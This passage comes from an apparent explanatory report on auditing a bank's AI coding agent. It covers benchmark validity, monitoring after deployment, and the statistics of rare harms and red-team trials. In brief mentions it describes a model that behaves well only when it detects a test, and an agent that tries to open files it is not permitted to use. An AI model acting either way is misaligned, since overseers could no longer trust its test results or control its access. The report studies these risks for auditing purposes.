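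The relation may also change over time. In METR's study of maintainers, the share of AI-written changes that passed the automated tests was about 24 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would accept, after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. The gap seemed to be widening by nearly ten points a year, but METR calls this weak evidence. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the widening was smaller and could be due to chance.

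Scores can also lose their meaning as a benchmark ages. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen the problems or their solutions in training. It recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. A bank that had learned how much time it saved when a model scored ten points higher on the old benchmark would have to measure this again for the new one.

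The evidence supports using scores to choose which models to audit, but not yet to predict how much time a new model will save. The bank could improve its predictions by testing every new model on a private set of past tasks, which suppliers could not train on. It would still need an occasional audit to check that better results on the private set led to faster work.

### Watching the agent after the audit

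An audit covers the months when it took place. Afterwards the supplier updates the model, programmers find new uses for it, and the bank's own software changes. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should keep measuring a system after release, continuously checking whether it meets each requirement, such as a limit on errors, while allowing for uncertainty.

The bank can do this by delaying each major update for a few teams chosen at random. Those teams use the previous version for a month while the rest use the new one, and the difference between the two groups' times is an estimate of the update's effect. Few people should object, because nobody has to work without AI.

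Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the bank tests every week for a change in the agent's error rate and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the weekly risk to 0.1% brings the yearly risk down to about 5%, but the bank will then be slower to notice a real problem.

Little official guidance exists on how to do any of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on the subject in 2025, and its report on them (NIST 2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods such as field studies and incident tracking. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary, notes that the EU's AI Act introduces binding duties to monitor systems on the market, while the NIST report found no validated methods or agreed measures for doing so. Companies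 may therefore comply by collecting large amounts of data without a particular question to answer. With a written claim like the bank's, they would at least know what to measure.

### Harms too rare to count

The bank may also want to know whether the agent could do something disastrous, such as deleting customers' accounts. During the audit, the 31 teams with the agent work on 620 tasks. Suppose none of the tasks ends in disaster. If each task had an independent probability p of disaster, the chance of completing n tasks without one would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give at least a 5% chance of no disasters is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

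For 620 tasks, the upper limit is about 0.5%, or one disaster in every 207 tasks. If the bank makes 50,000 software changes a year, it could still have as many as 240 disasters a year despite the clean audit. It would need about three million clean tasks to show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million. RAND used the same arithmetic to get its figure of 275 million driverless miles without a death.

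*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning, which statisticians formalized in 1983, to tests in which people try to make an AI model produce something harmful. A record with no failures is useful evidence about fairly common harms. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 independent trials without a failure, and some public benchmarks are larger than that.

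A clean test record is weak evidence about how often a model causes rare harms. Suppose an auditor considers it equally likely that a model fails once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. After 520 trials without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur finds that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small to test for rare catastrophes.

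The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. If 500 test questions are variations on one trick, they may amount to little more than a single trial. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass millions of trials, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

Improving the design of trials can provide more evidence than running more of them. Kaur gives the example of a method of attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would need about 4,400 questions to provide as much evidence. These success rates are illustrative. An auditor could measure the real ones only by trying the method on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and for the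 most serious harms there may be no such models.

A retrospective audit also can only examine what has already happened. The bank can tolerate a few poor months while it learns from slow software changes, but waiting for evidence is unacceptable when the first evidence would be a disaster, such as the loss of every customer's records or an epidemic that a model helped someone start. The bank should therefore prevent the agent from deleting live data and practise restoring its backups before the February rollout, whatever the supplier says about the risk.

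The bank can also count near misses, such as when the agent tries to use files it has no permission to open. These are more common than disasters, so a few months of logs may be enough to show whether an update has made them more or less frequent. To estimate the risk of disaster from that count, the bank must also estimate how often a near miss would get past every other safeguard. If no near miss has ever done so, this second estimate is a judgement about events that have not happened, and the bank should label it as one.
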